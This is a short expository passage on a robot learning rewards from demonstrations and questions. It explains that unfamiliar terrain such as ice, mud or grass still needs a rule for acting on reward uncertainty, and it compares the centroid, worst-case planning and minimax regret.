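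Demonstrations and questions can't cover every terrain the robot might meet. Suppose its new yard has a patch of ice, which appeared in no demonstration or question. If the robot can't stop and ask, the engineer must already have set a range of possible rewards for unfamiliar terrain and a rule for acting on that range. If the operator has time for only one question and it settles the reward for mud, the engineer still needs a rule for the grass, because the centroid, worst-case planning and minimax regret each give a different answer about it.
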